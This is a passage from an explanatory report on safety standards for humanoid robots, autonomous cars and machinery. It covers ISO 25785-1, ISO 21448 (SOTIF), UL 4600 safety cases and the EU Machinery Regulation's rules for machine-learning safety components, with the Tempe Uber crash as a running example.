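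Humanoid robots are harder to fit into existing rules, because cutting the power, which usually makes a factory arm safe, can make a two-legged robot fall. According to a notice of a proposed new standard from BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover factories.

The proposal became ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that balance actively on legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, an earlier stage than the final draft of ISO 13482. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. The draft would therefore not cover a humanoid robot in someone's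 home.

Companies are moving ahead with humanoid robots before the standard for them, ISO 25785-1, is final. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, although many applications still need a remote human operator. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards. Until ISO 25785-1 is final, manufacturers can use parts of other standards, but there is no agreed test for whether a humanoid stops safely near a person without falling.

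### Road vehicles and harm without a fault

In the Tempe crash, Uber's car reported no faults, yet its software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The car industry's traditional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error that makes a component depart from its design. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, a subject engineers call "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

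The standard distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A specification can be incomplete, as Uber's was when it made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A component can also perform too poorly for its task, as Uber's classifier did when it kept reclassifying the woman. A weakness causes harm only when the car meets a triggering condition, which in Tempe was a person pushing a bicycle across the road between junctions. Manufacturers have to search for combinations of weakness and condition, estimate the risk, and then improve the software or restrict where the car drives.

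ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Developers can test how a system handles a known hazard, such as low sun shining into a camera, and fix any problems. Unknown hazards are harder to address because developers can't design a test for a situation they haven't thought of. The effect of reflective strips on pedestrian detection may have been an unknown hazard for some manufacturers until the IIHS tested it. The standard requires developers to look for unknown hazards through varied simulation and driving, and to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

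ISO 21448 does not set a maximum rate at which a car may miss people. Each company chooses and justifies its own criterion, so two cars can follow the standard and miss pedestrians at very different rates. That flexibility is probably unavoidable in a standard that covers everything from lane keeping to robotaxis, but it means that a statement of compliance is little evidence of how well a car recognises people unless the company publishes the criterion and the results.

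UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires that reasoning to be presented as a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe in the places where it will operate. Koopman, whose analysis of the San Francisco crash appears earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, including weaknesses in perception, but lets developers choose their sensors and software. It also requires independent assessment.

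A company might claim, for example, that its car will not hit someone just because the classifier has mislabelled them. It could argue that the planner also avoids unlabelled obstacles and keeps an object's tracking history when the label changes. The evidence might include track tests with people pushing bicycles, simulations in which labels switch, and records of near misses. An assessor should then look for conditions that would make the argument fail, such as an obstacle too low for the lidar to detect.

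UL 4600 also calls for companies to keep checking their assumptions after vehicles enter service. If Uber had counted the people its operators encountered crossing mid-block, it would have had regular evidence against its design before the fatal crash.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence. A poor assessor may accept a long document that leaves out the decisive hazard. Fixed tests, such as those in FMVSS 127, are harder to dispute but cover far fewer situations. The two approaches complement each other because a safety case can include rare situations and a shared test lets outsiders compare cars.

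### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards have more force when a law relies on them. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It will apply to factory robots, driverless trucks and many service robots, but generally not to cars, which have their own approval rules.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation largely keeps the factory approach. These machines must either work in an enclosed and protected zone or carry devices that detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a risk, and a machine that stops for all three does not have to distinguish between them.

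The regulation sets stricter rules for learned software that performs a safety function. These rules cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess these products, even if the manufacturer follows an official standard. Makers of more conventional devices that detect people may still certify their own products if they fully apply the relevant listed standards.

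The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A system that keeps learning while it works in a factory plainly qualifies. A neural network that the manufacturer froze before sale no longer changes, but its behaviour still comes from training data instead of explicit rules. If frozen networks count, almost any safety function that relies on a learned person detector will need outside assessment. If they don't, the category could exclude most perception software sold today, which is known to have trouble with people who look unlike those in its training images.

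Manufacturers have a reason to keep learned perception out of the safety function. A warehouse robot can use a neural network to plan a smoother route around people while an ordinary laser scanner triggers the stop. The network's mistakes then cause delays more often than injuries, as long as the scanner covers everywhere a person could be.

The regulation also requires the control systems of machines with self-evolving safety software to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The published accounts of the factory deaths include no such records, though the new requirement would probably not have covered a robot as simple as the one at the pepper plant in Goseong.
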